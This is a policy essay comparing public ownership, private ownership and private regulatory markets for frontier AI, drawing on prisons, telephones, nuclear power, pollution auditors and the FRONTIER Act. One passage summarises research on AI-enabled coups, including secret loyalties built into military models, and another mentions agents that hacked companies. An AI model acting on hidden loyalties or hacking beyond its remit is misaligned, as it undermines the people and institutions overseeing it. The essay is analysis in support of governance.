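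How much losing staff matters also depends on what the government wants. If it wants the strongest possible model for its armed forces, it needs to keep the people who can build the next one. If it wants to stop a dangerous model, it needs to secure the weights and prevent anyone from training another. Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, so seizing one company would achieve little unless the government also restricted the companies that hired them.

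These difficulties favour control rather than ownership, at least until a crisis. The Cairo Review expects American developers to become something like defence contractors, privately owned but tied to the state by security clearances, reporting requirements and priority government orders. It names four events that could push the government further: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

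### China's means of control

China can direct its AI companies without owning them, through party channels, security reviews, data rules, model registration, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state enterprises. It also uses very small ownership stakes. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government owns almost 10 per cent of Intel but has no director on its board.

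The Cairo Review argues that Chinese officials could take over a leading developer more easily than Washington could, but that they too might lose its best researchers and slow its work. A 2025 law reaffirms the role of private companies in the Chinese economy, and official plans emphasise attracting talent and giving private companies access to computing power. The greatest difference between the two countries is a company's ability to refuse. Anthropic could sue the Department of War and win one of its two cases, whereas a Chinese developer would have little chance of defeating the state in court over national security.

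## What changes when the state is the owner

A private company can refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but a state-owned company has to comply. Ownership also affects how hard managers cut costs, how much they invent and how willing officials are to punish them. Economists have studied these effects in prisons, power plants and water utilities. The United States has tried public and private control of telephones and nuclear power.

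### Who fills the gaps in a contract

A government can run a service itself or pay a company to run it. The choice matters only when a contract can't specify everything important, and Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) study this case in *The Proper Scope of Government*. For instance, a contract can require a prison to train its guards, but good training is hard to define in writing. Whoever owns the prison decides everything the contract leaves open.

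In their model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort i into improving quality, which is worth q(i) after its own costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager $1. It is best for society if the manager adds each kind of effort until one more unit brings $1 of net benefit, so that c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and q′(i) = 1, where the prime means the change from one more unit of effort.

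A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval. It keeps the savings while the public bears the loss of quality, so it cuts too far, until c′(e) = 1. It can't charge for an improvement unless the government agrees, and under the model's assumptions the two split the gain equally. The owner therefore stops improving quality too soon, at q′(i)/2 = 1.

A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, so the government can refuse harmful cuts. But the government can also replace the manager and still carry out part of the manager's idea. If λ is the share of the gain that depends on this particular manager, the manager receives half of that share and stops at λ(c′(e) − b′(e))/2 = 1 and λq′(i)/2 = 1, which is too little of both. A later paper, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, argues instead that incentives are weak because public managers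 lack control of what they run and the government is readier to cover their losses.

In this model, a private owner always has lower costs than a public one, but the quality it provides can be higher or lower. Public ownership is clearly better if cost-cutting destroys nearly as much value as it saves, and either improvements matter little or the public manager is almost irreplaceable.

The table uses invented figures to show the net gain over the basic service, in millions of dollars. Here c(e) = 4√e, λ = 0.5, and q(i) is 4√i if the scope for improvement is small and 12√i if it is large.

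| Value lost for each $1 saved | Scope for improvement | Gain with a private owner | Gain with a public owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | Small | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| $0.90 | Small | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| $0.90 | Large | 23.8 | 15.8 |
| $4.00 | Large | −1.0 | 15.8 |

Hart and colleagues think American prisons fit the second row. Private prisons cost about 10 per cent less, mainly because they pay guards less. In a 15-month comparison of three Tennessee prisons, the private one reported 214 injuries and the two public ones reported 21 and 51, though the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. The case for private ownership is stronger for weapons, because a government can test whether a weapon works and new designs are very valuable.

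Frontier AI has enormous room for improvement, so it belongs in one of the last two rows. The last row drops the original model's assumption that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. Skipping a $50 million safety test that would have prevented $200 million of damage causes $4 of damage for every $1 saved. With these figures, public ownership becomes better once the damage exceeds about $1.90 per $1 saved.

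But a government could make the test compulsory without buying the company. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another kind of incomplete contract, so the case for public ownership depends on how much safety work officials cannot specify in a rule. They probably can't specify much of it at present, because researchers still disagree about how to show that a model is safe. Competition won't correct a private owner's shortcuts that raise the risk of a catastrophe, because customers can't see that risk.

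Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, so λ may be higher in an AI laboratory than in a prison. That would make a public laboratory more inventive than the table suggests, but only if its staff could bargain for a share of what they create. Schneier and Sanders's plan to pay researchers civil-service salaries would remove most of their incentive to innovate.

### A government that regulates itself

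The model assumes a government that wants the best for the public and can see what its managers do. A real state-owned laboratory would still need a regulator, and Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, explain why public agencies are difficult to regulate. A company can usually pass the cost of complying with a rule on to its customers, while a public agency has to persuade politicians to fund it. Penalties also deter an agency less, because it has no shareholders and few competitors, taxpayers pay its fines, and a regulator is unlikely to shut down a town's only water supply.

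Agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, lost a series of court cases over the damage its Tellico Dam would do to an endangered species. It then obtained an exemption from Congress.

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on two American environmental laws. They used records for about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and for about 4,300 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences such as size, local poverty and state.

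| Measure | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air pollution violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Unsafe or badly treated drinking water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air pollution violation | 1% less likely | No |
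| A fine for an air pollution violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in air pollution are smaller than the percentages make them look. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke the rules in a given year, and about 5 per cent were serious violators. Public ownership added roughly one percentage point to each figure. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every other type of large polluter. The evidence that regulators fine public facilities less often is stronger than the evidence that they are more lenient with them in general.

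In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said that privatising public utilities is "not the only solution" and that governments could also give agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

A national AI laboratory would probably be harder to discipline than a local water company. A fine of $1 million a day would move money from one federal account to another. The laboratory's regulator and managers might answer to the same president. Few officials would dare to suspend models that the armed forces used. The regulator would have more power if private developers remained as alternative suppliers.

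### A year of government telephones

In 1918 AT&T, a private company, dominated the American telephone industry through its Bell System. The Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* values Bell's property at about $1.2 billion and all other telephone companies' property at no more than $400 million. AT&T had agreed in 1913 to limit its takeovers of rivals. In *The Wires Go to War*, Janson and Yoo (2013) argue that this agreement protected competition better than most historians have believed.

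The federal government took control of AT&T on 31 July 1918, citing the risk of spies and strikes during the First World War. Shareholders still owned the company, but the Post Office ran it for a year. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had no staff who knew how to operate a telephone system, so he kept the existing managers. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. The government maintained AT&T's dividend of $8 a share and took on all the financial risk.

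Burleson raised long-distance charges by 20 per cent, approved higher local charges and let companies charge for installation, although supporters of public ownership had expected prices to fall once nobody needed a profit. The increases in long-distance and local charges came to about $50 million. Wartime inflation explains at least part of this. Burleson also introduced cheap night calls, which spread traffic more evenly over the day. A private company might have raised its prices too, but state regulators could have stopped it more easily. Regulators in ten states won court orders against some of Burleson's increases, but the Supreme Court overturned the orders because the federal government was in charge.

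Competition also suffered that year. Burleson believed the country needed a single telephone system, so he told rival companies to plan mergers and approved 34 of them. When an undersea telegraph cable company refused to combine operations with its main competitor, he removed its leaders from control.

This looks like regulatory capture, but it would be hard to prove. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, became Burleson's confidential adviser and lobbied him persistently for the long-distance increase. The president of Western Union had told Vail that the government would "raise your rates and get you new money". But Burleson seems to have wanted a single system for his own reasons, and an AT&T executive later denied that the company had supported the takeover. Burleson may have agreed with Vail without needing persuasion, though the effect on smaller companies was the same either way.

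The government returned the telephones to private control on 31 July 1919. Researchers at the University of Michigan note that regulators then restricted or banned local competition in many places and supervised AT&T's prices and service. Under this arrangement, AT&T's Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947. But AT&T kept most other companies' equipment off its network until regulators intervened in 1968. The share of farms with a telephone fell from 39 per cent in 1920 to 25 per cent after the Great Depression.

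Britain kept public ownership for much longer, and its early history shows a different danger, which is that a state owner may also license its competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* recounts that the British Post Office had owned the inland telegraph since 1870. In 1880 a court ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph, so private telephone companies needed a licence from the Post Office, whose telegraph business they threatened. A government that owned one AI developer and licensed the others would have the same conflict of interest.

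A single year of wartime control is almost no evidence of how public ownership affects innovation. Mergers were also more attractive for telephones than they are for AI, because a telephone is more useful if it can reach everyone, whereas two people can work together well with different AI models. The episode is better evidence about staffing. A government that takes over an industry it doesn't understand will probably leave the same people in charge, and they may get a guaranteed income as well as public authority.

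### Nuclear power and the agency with two jobs

American nuclear technology began as a state monopoly and later moved to private ownership. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission controlled the country's reactors and the material for bombs, and private companies worked as its contractors. This arrangement did not prevent innovation. A government reactor first produced electricity in 1951, and the navy launched a nuclear submarine in 1954.

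State ownership of US nuclear weapons sites made dangerous behaviour easy to hide. In December 1949, officials at the Hanford site in Washington State released a large amount of radioactive iodine into the air as an experiment, and people living nearby did not find out until 1986. In 2001, Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government* described the Energy Department's nuclear sites as the worst hazardous waste problems in the country. The state polluted these sites without a profit motive. It was making weapons quickly and in secret, and for decades it inspected the sites itself.

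In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them. The commission now had to promote the industry and judge whether its reactors were safe. These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers said they lacked enough information to be sure that a planned reactor near Detroit would not endanger the public. The commission allowed construction anyway and at first kept the advice from Congress. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although very little radiation escaped.

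Private ownership brought many new operators, but four manufacturers built most of the reactors. In 1957 Congress encouraged companies to enter by limiting their liability for accidents. The commission's chairman was wrong when he predicted in 1954 that electricity would become "too cheap to meter". Construction costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, and utilities cancelled the reactors they ordered after 1973. Economists still argue about how much of this was due to safety rules and how much to high interest rates, weak demand and poor management.

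Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The following January, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and promotion. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Splitting the agency was sensible, but many of the same people continued to do the work, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived among the regulators.

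AI is harder to control than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are scarce, and inspectors can weigh them, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes. The government also paid for most of the early work on nuclear energy and already employed the experts, whereas private companies created today's AI models. But the conflict between promoting the technology and keeping it safe is much the same. The White House already wants American developers to beat China and decides which models they may release, and owning shares in those developers would make the conflict worse.

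### The argument about power

Supporters of public ownership want decisions about AI to be made by people voters can remove. Ackerman argues that the public cannot see inside the labs and must guess whether developers are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to attract investors. He finds it intolerable that researchers who think AI might cause human extinction keep building it for a few rich owners. A public owner could inspect everything, share the profits and wait longer before a release, because it would have no investors to satisfy.

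Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that a group of democracies pay one or more companies to build the most advanced AI and ban large training runs elsewhere. With no competitor, the project could pause for a few months at a dangerous stage, which its author thinks could be "hugely valuable". It could also forbid especially dangerous uses.

Several governments would own the project, so that no single country could use it to dominate the others. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding countries, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. The author has since become more doubtful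 about the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe.

Opponents reply that governments hurry too. The United States had more than 31,000 nuclear warheads in the 1960s, and its leaders were not trying to make a profit. The same could happen in a race with China, which could still build its own AI under the international plan.

Public ownership also doesn't guarantee that the public knows what is going on. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. A secret AI project could be just as hard for voters to control.

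Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worries most about speech. He cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, has warned of a "Central Government AI" with great power over information and behaviour. Yet the broadcasters Thierer cites are licensed private companies, so his example counts at least as much against licensing as against public ownership.

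Surveillance is a stronger example of what private ownership can prevent. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance. If the department had owned Claude, nobody outside the government could have refused. Supporters of public ownership can reply that the department turned to other suppliers, and that citizens should get this protection from the law, not from a chief executive they did not elect. But the law protects citizens only if officials obey it, so a company that can refuse is a useful second safeguard.

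The most serious objection concerns a seizure of power. Hart and colleagues would never privatise nuclear weapons, because a private owner could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid. A general could try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for a company to break its contract before acting. If AI is a weapon of mass destruction, as Ackerman believes, this is a good argument for public control, unless the person who wants to misuse the weapon is the head of the government.

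Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs and obeyed one leader would remove this obstacle. A small group could also build secret loyalties into models that the armed forces use, or keep exclusive access to the best systems for planning and hacking.

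The head of a private company could also attempt some of this, so private ownership does not fully protect against it. But a company would first have to defeat the state, while a president who controlled both the army and the only advanced AI would have fewer opponents. The risk from public ownership is greatest when one government owns every leading developer, and much smaller when a public laboratory competes with private ones.

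The two sides also disagree about money. Supporters see shares in AI companies as a way to spread the gains. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) treats OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 per cent stake as a payment to avoid attacks by President Trump, and asks who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. Thierer cites OECD reports that politicians use state-owned companies for patronage and political finance. Hart and colleagues add that corruption can lead to too much privatisation or too little. Officials who take bribes may sell public assets too readily, because a private buyer can pay more for a permanent right than an employee can for a job, while those who reward supporters with jobs may keep too much in public hands.

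On the whole, the evidence supports public ownership less than the theory does. In theory, a benevolent state owner would take more care over safety than a company racing its competitors, but the nuclear record shows how far a real government can fall short. A regulator that can stop a release may provide some of the same benefit without the state both owning the model and inspecting it.

### Bostrom's alternative of wide shareholding

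The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes to spread ownership without giving it to a state. Under his Open Global Investment model, one or more companies would build artificial general intelligence and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The government of the host country, probably the United States, would regulate safety and could stop a dangerous AI model, but it would promise not to seize the companies or impose special taxes on them.

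The industry is already partly like this. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Google's parent company, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Bostrom presents the model tentatively, as an option to compare with others. Its main practical advantage is that it relies on existing company and property law, so nobody would have to negotiate a new treaty organisation first.

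He also argues that private ownership would be fairer to the world than American nationalisation. Only 4.2 per cent of people live in the United States. If they shared a national AI project equally and everyone else got nothing, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for total inequality, would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is between 0.90 and 0.92. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the gains further.

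The comparison depends on whose point of view one takes. An American with no savings would get an equal share of a national project but nothing directly from Bostrom's plan. The figures for share ownership also measure wealth better than control. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued a billion one-vote shares and a million 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have half the votes and about a thousandth of the profits. He would like votes to be widely spread as well, but founders have good reason to resist that.

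Foreign investors would need to believe that the United States would keep its promise. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres and model weights abroad, where Washington could not easily seize them. American data centres could also be built to stop working unless a certain number of countries regularly sent them coded signals. These measures would make seizure less tempting, but extra copies of the weights would give thieves more targets, and the US government is unlikely to let foreign governments switch off computers its armed forces depend on.

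Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. To get a single company, the government could refuse licences to all the others, creating a government-mandated monopoly with private shareholders. He thinks this might let the company pause at a dangerous moment. He also accepts that ordinary rule-making could be too slow for such technology, so officials might have to work inside the company, which could be close to soft nationalisation.

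A larger problem is that spreading shares widely to protect the company from the government could also make it harder to regulate, which is what people who worry about regulatory capture already fear. Bostrom wants politically powerful people at home and abroad to own shares so that they will oppose a seizure. The same people would lose money if a regulator delayed a profitable model or banned a dangerous one, so they might oppose that too.

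## Rules designed to limit both capture and state power

Companies have good reason to try to influence the only agency that grants licences, and a government that owns an AI laboratory has to inspect itself. Several proposals would divide power over AI among private inspectors, courts and competing developers to avoid both problems. Each would create a new office or market that companies could also try to influence.

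### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the goals of AI regulation and private regulators compete to achieve them. They propose this because they think officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and the industry bodies that write technical standards in their place don't answer to voters. The system would regulate Clark's own company, Anthropic.

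Their most detailed example concerns models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make such a weapon. Each developer would choose a licensed company, pay it and follow its requirements. The experts would keep checking the companies' work and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that did it badly.

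Private regulators would compete on price and convenience but not on strictness, because the government would require the same results from all of them. One that could test a model in two days instead of two weeks would win clients. Hadfield and Clark think only such profits will attract enough engineers and investment for regulation to keep up with AI. Officials would have perhaps five or ten private regulators to watch instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

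The frontier may be too small for such a market, as Hadfield and Clark concede when they discuss industries with only two or three companies. If five developers shared three private regulators, at least one regulator would have a single client and would lose all its income if it offended that client. A government-mandated oligopoly would make this worse. Private regulators would be less dependent on any one developer if they also inspected banks, hospitals and other companies that use AI.

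Catastrophes are also too rare to reveal which regulators do good work. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year and a bad one lets it rise to 1 per cent. Even under the bad one, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe in ten years. Officials can count car accidents, but for frontier AI they would have to judge a regulator's methods, which requires much of the expertise the system was meant to make unnecessary.

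Hadfield and Clark give two examples of what happens when governments don't check private inspectors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from liability for their mistakes. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work and had too little money to supervise it properly before two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

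The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, is the closest current proposal to this model. It would require officials to revoke the licence of a private evaluator that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. But evaluators could only recommend changes, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators could impose requirements and collect fines. Fathom, a group that promotes independent AI verification, praises the bill for relying on "a competitive market of independent verifiers". The Foundation for American Innovation likes that the bill does not fix technical standards in law. Some in the industry disagree. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

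### Why a developer would choose a mild evaluator

Both Hadfield and Clark's plan and the FRONTIER Act let developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Suppose a new model has a one-in-four chance of having a serious flaw, and finding it before release would cost the developer $100 million in delay. A strict evaluator finds 80 per cent of such flaws and a lenient one finds 40 per cent. The expected cost of delay is $20 million with the strict evaluator and $10 million with the lenient one, so the developer would pay up to $10 million more for the lenient evaluator.

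An undetected flaw can also hurt the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. Let q be the chance of a flaw, g the gap between the two evaluators' detection rates, D the cost of delay and L the developer's loss from an undetected flaw. Choosing the mild evaluator saves the developer qg(D − L) on average. If q is 0.25, g is 0.4, D is $100 million and L is $30 million, the saving is $7 million. The developer prefers the strict evaluator only if L is greater than D. Harm to the public affects the choice only as far as the developer has to pay for it.

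Evaluators can become lenient without being bribed, because strict ones lose clients. Credit ratings provide some evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of one agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

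### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors. Factories and auditors said in interviews that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements. Under the state's existing safeguards, auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

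The experiment covered 473 factories for two years. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a common fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning.
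- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The changes reduced false reports by about 80 per cent. Factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest improved most, probably because they expected the regulator to see the true figures. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes, the regulator then began changing its rules to make audits independent.

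The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. The results are still a serious warning about relying on the threat of losing a licence, because Gujarat's auditors faced that threat for years and kept writing false reports.

### Adapting the remedies to AI

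Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. It works less well if evaluators are few or have different skills, since a hacking specialist may know little about virology. Officials could draw at random from those qualified for each test, but developers would then lobby over who counts as qualified, and the draw would be pointless if everyone on the list were lenient. The idea also has powerful opponents. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to some new securities, but the final law ordered only a study of the plan.

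Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would stop developers from withholding payment or offering more for a mild report. Each developer could contribute according to its revenue, so small companies would pay less. But paying evaluators a flat fee gives them a reason to do as little work as possible, so someone has to check their work. If an evaluator could save $2 million by skipping tests and had a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to deter it.

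An evaluator's work is harder to check for AI than for factory smoke, because two competent teams can disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous, while two engineers with working instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney. Repeating an evaluator's tests would catch one that skipped them or misreported the results, but would be less useful against one that chose easy tests.

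Officials could publicly rate evaluators by how often repeat tests contradicted them, although the Gujarat experiment did not include public ratings. Hospitals or banks could then refuse models that a poorly rated evaluator had approved. But developers could use the same ratings to find the most lenient evaluator. Ratings would therefore help most if evaluators were assigned at random, or where customers care more about safety than about getting the newest model.

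If evaluators were liable for careless work, they would have a reason to be strict even with clients they wanted to keep. The FRONTIER Act mostly removes this reason, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an evaluator that followed the Act and the official guidance could not lose such a case. This is worryingly similar to the protection rating agencies had. Unlimited liability would not work well either, because an evaluator with $20 million cannot pay for a $1 billion disaster and might leave the business. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have its own money at risk and therefore a reason to check the evaluator's work.

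The FRONTIER Act has no random assignment or common fund. It lets officials order extra assessments to reproduce an evaluator's findings, but does not require them to do so regularly or to use a different evaluator. Congress could turn this into a Gujarat-style check by requiring both. The Act also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the evaluators are independent and whether there are enough of them to compete.

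### Protection from lawsuits in return for oversight

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes making private oversight voluntary and rewarding developers who accept it. He fears that a single regulator would grow more burdensome over time, and that judges and juries without expertise would otherwise set the first safety standards through lawsuits. He was then a fellow at Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation.

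A government commission would license private bodies that were technically skilled and independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety standards and audit its members once a year. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could not sue the developer. Ball compares this to telephone companies, which are not responsible for fraud over the phone. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026 could still have sued.

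The commission could revoke a lax body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose protection. Careful developers would then avoid lenient bodies, because another member's disaster could expose them to lawsuits. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would use it only for serious misconduct. If three leading developers were divided between two bodies, revoking one licence would strip protection from one or two of the country's most important companies. The commission might not dare to do this, and the affected companies would lobby together to stop it.

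The protection can also make mild evaluators more attractive. Suppose a strict evaluator would cause a delay that costs a developer $100 million, while a mild one would miss a flaw that costs it $120 million, mostly in lawsuits over misuse. The developer would choose the strict evaluator. If certification cut its loss from the flaw to $30 million, it would choose the mild one, unless the threat of losing the certificate was enough to change its choice.

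Victims would bear losses they might otherwise have recovered. Ball replies that only about half of the money from lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his plan doesn't include one. He does suggest limiting the protection to harms below a threshold such as $500 million, which would keep the incentive to prevent the worst disasters.

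A certificate could also become a barrier to entry, since a newcomer without one would face lawsuits that the leading companies would not. Ball hopes specialised bodies would serve start-ups and open-weight developers. The people running these bodies would probably come from the leading companies, so he suggests requiring them to sell their shares and limiting how many staff have worked in the industry. The FRONTIER Act borrows the idea of licensed private bodies but gives the legal protection to the evaluators instead of the developers.

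### Equal access and the separation of businesses

Inspectors can make a model safer without reducing the market power of the company that owns it. Sitaraman and Narechania propose to address that power with rules drawn from the regulation of railways, telephones and other utilities. They would apply these rules especially to companies that own both a cloud business and a model developer.

An equal-access rule would require a cloud company to offer every developer the same prices and terms. Equal prices can still favor the company's own model developer. Suppose an hour of computing costs the company $1 and it charges every developer $3, including its own. The extra $2 its own developer pays stays within the company, while an outside developer is $2 poorer. Sitaraman and Narechania therefore consider letting regulators set the price as well, which would give the companies a new decision to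 lobby over every year.

Separation would forbid a cloud company from developing models. It is easier to enforce than a rule requiring the company to treat rivals fairly, because officials need to know only which businesses the company is in. Google, for example, would have to give up either its cloud business or Google DeepMind. Companies would have fewer decisions to lobby over, though they would fight hard for exemptions. Separation could lead to worse models if designing chips, data centres and models together improves them.

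Interoperability rules, which require different companies' systems to work together, would let a developer train a model on one cloud and run it on another. Sitaraman and Narechania compare this to keeping a phone number when changing phone companies.

They also see licences as a possible antimonopoly tool. Competing American railways once built duplicate tracks, cut prices and went bankrupt, and restricting entry can prevent such waste. The same reasoning could justify protecting three AI developers from a fourth. Regulators would then have to keep prices down themselves, because the licensed companies would face less competition.

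A rule requiring equal access to the models themselves could conflict with safety, because a developer sometimes needs to refuse a dangerous customer or a rival that wants to distil its model. The rule would need a security exception, which a company could misuse to keep out competitors.

Goldstein and Salib warn that utility-style regulation may reduce innovation. This concern applies most clearly to price controls on models, which would cut the profits from developing new ones. It is a weaker argument against separating cloud companies from developers, because Goldstein and Salib did not analyse the cloud business.

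### Public AI beside private companies

A public option is a service that the government provides at a set price alongside private ones, like a public library in a town with bookshops. Sitaraman and Narechania propose one for cloud computing and another for data. Researchers and start-ups could use them without depending on Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and the competition might keep private companies' prices down. Unlike nationalisation, a public option leaves private developers free to refuse the government's demands.

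A public plan to widen access to computing could still leave the large cloud companies in control. Sitaraman and Narechania noted that a plan for a National AI Research Resource might buy its capacity from them. Public money would then strengthen the companies that the plan was supposed to make researchers less dependent on.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood attacks a more ambitious version, a 2024 Vanderbilt report proposing that the government build everything from chips to applications. Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, considers staffing the biggest obstacle. He says the "more affordable mission-driven staff" envisioned in the report don't exist in frontier AI. In his view, the government would have to pay some staff more than the president, who earns $400,000 a year, and also offer a clear mission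 and a workplace that didn't frustrate its best people.

Lockwood also objects to paying for a second set of data centres and models when private companies already have them. Anthropic alone now spends about $70 billion a year, more than a third of the $200 billion in research and development spending that Congress oversees. Expensive chips could sit idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget. He thinks the government should work with companies instead, as it already does in supercomputing.

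His criticism is strong against a public rival at the frontier but weaker against a smaller public project. He himself praises Oak Ridge, a contractor-run government laboratory, and such laboratories can set salaries outside the civil-service scale. A public data centre for universities and safety researchers would not need the world's best model. It would lower prices less than a frontier rival would, but free open-weight models already lower them to some extent. If the government also licensed private developers, it would need to keep the public laboratory separate from the licensing office, so that officials had no reason to hold back the laboratory's competitors.

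### Safeguards in a licensing law

Legislators could write some protections into almost any licensing law. The FRONTIER Act is not a licence for developers, but it contains most of them:

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Current proposals and laws | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that spare small firms | Entrenchment | FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's framework, the three state laws | The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise thresholds but not lower them |
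| Decision deadlines | Refusal by delay | FRONTIER Act, for challenges to emergency orders | No deadline for licensing evaluators |
| Expiry dates | Temporary powers that become permanent | FRONTIER Act, for emergency orders | The Act itself does not expire |
| Published reasons | Secret standards and favours | FRONTIER Act, for final emergency orders | No duty to publish provisional orders |
| Court review | Abuse by officials | FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's leaked draft | Under the Act, very little before a final order |
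| Independently funded technical staff | Dependence on the companies' knowledge | Demis Hassabis's proposed industry-funded standards body | FRONTIER Act fees pay only for registration |

A deadline is only useful if the law specifies what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval protects the developer, but a company could submit more documents than officials could review in time. Automatic refusal lets officials block a model by doing nothing. A law could approve the model by default but pause the deadline while the developer was withholding information. The FRONTIER Act favours the developer, since a provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. Officials would also have 14 days to answer a request to lift an emergency order.

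The lack of a deadline for licensing evaluators is a serious gap. The duty to hire an evaluator begins only once an evaluator has been licensed, so an administration friendly to the industry could write the licensing rules on time but license nobody, and the duty would never begin. Congress could prevent this by setting a fixed start date and having government experts do the assessments until private evaluators were ready.

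Expiry dates suit some rules better than others. A cap on the number of developers should expire, because the companies it protects could otherwise keep it just by blocking repeal. But if a duty to report accidents expired every five years, the industry could end it by delaying the renewal vote. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to put expiry dates on the powers it grants the president.

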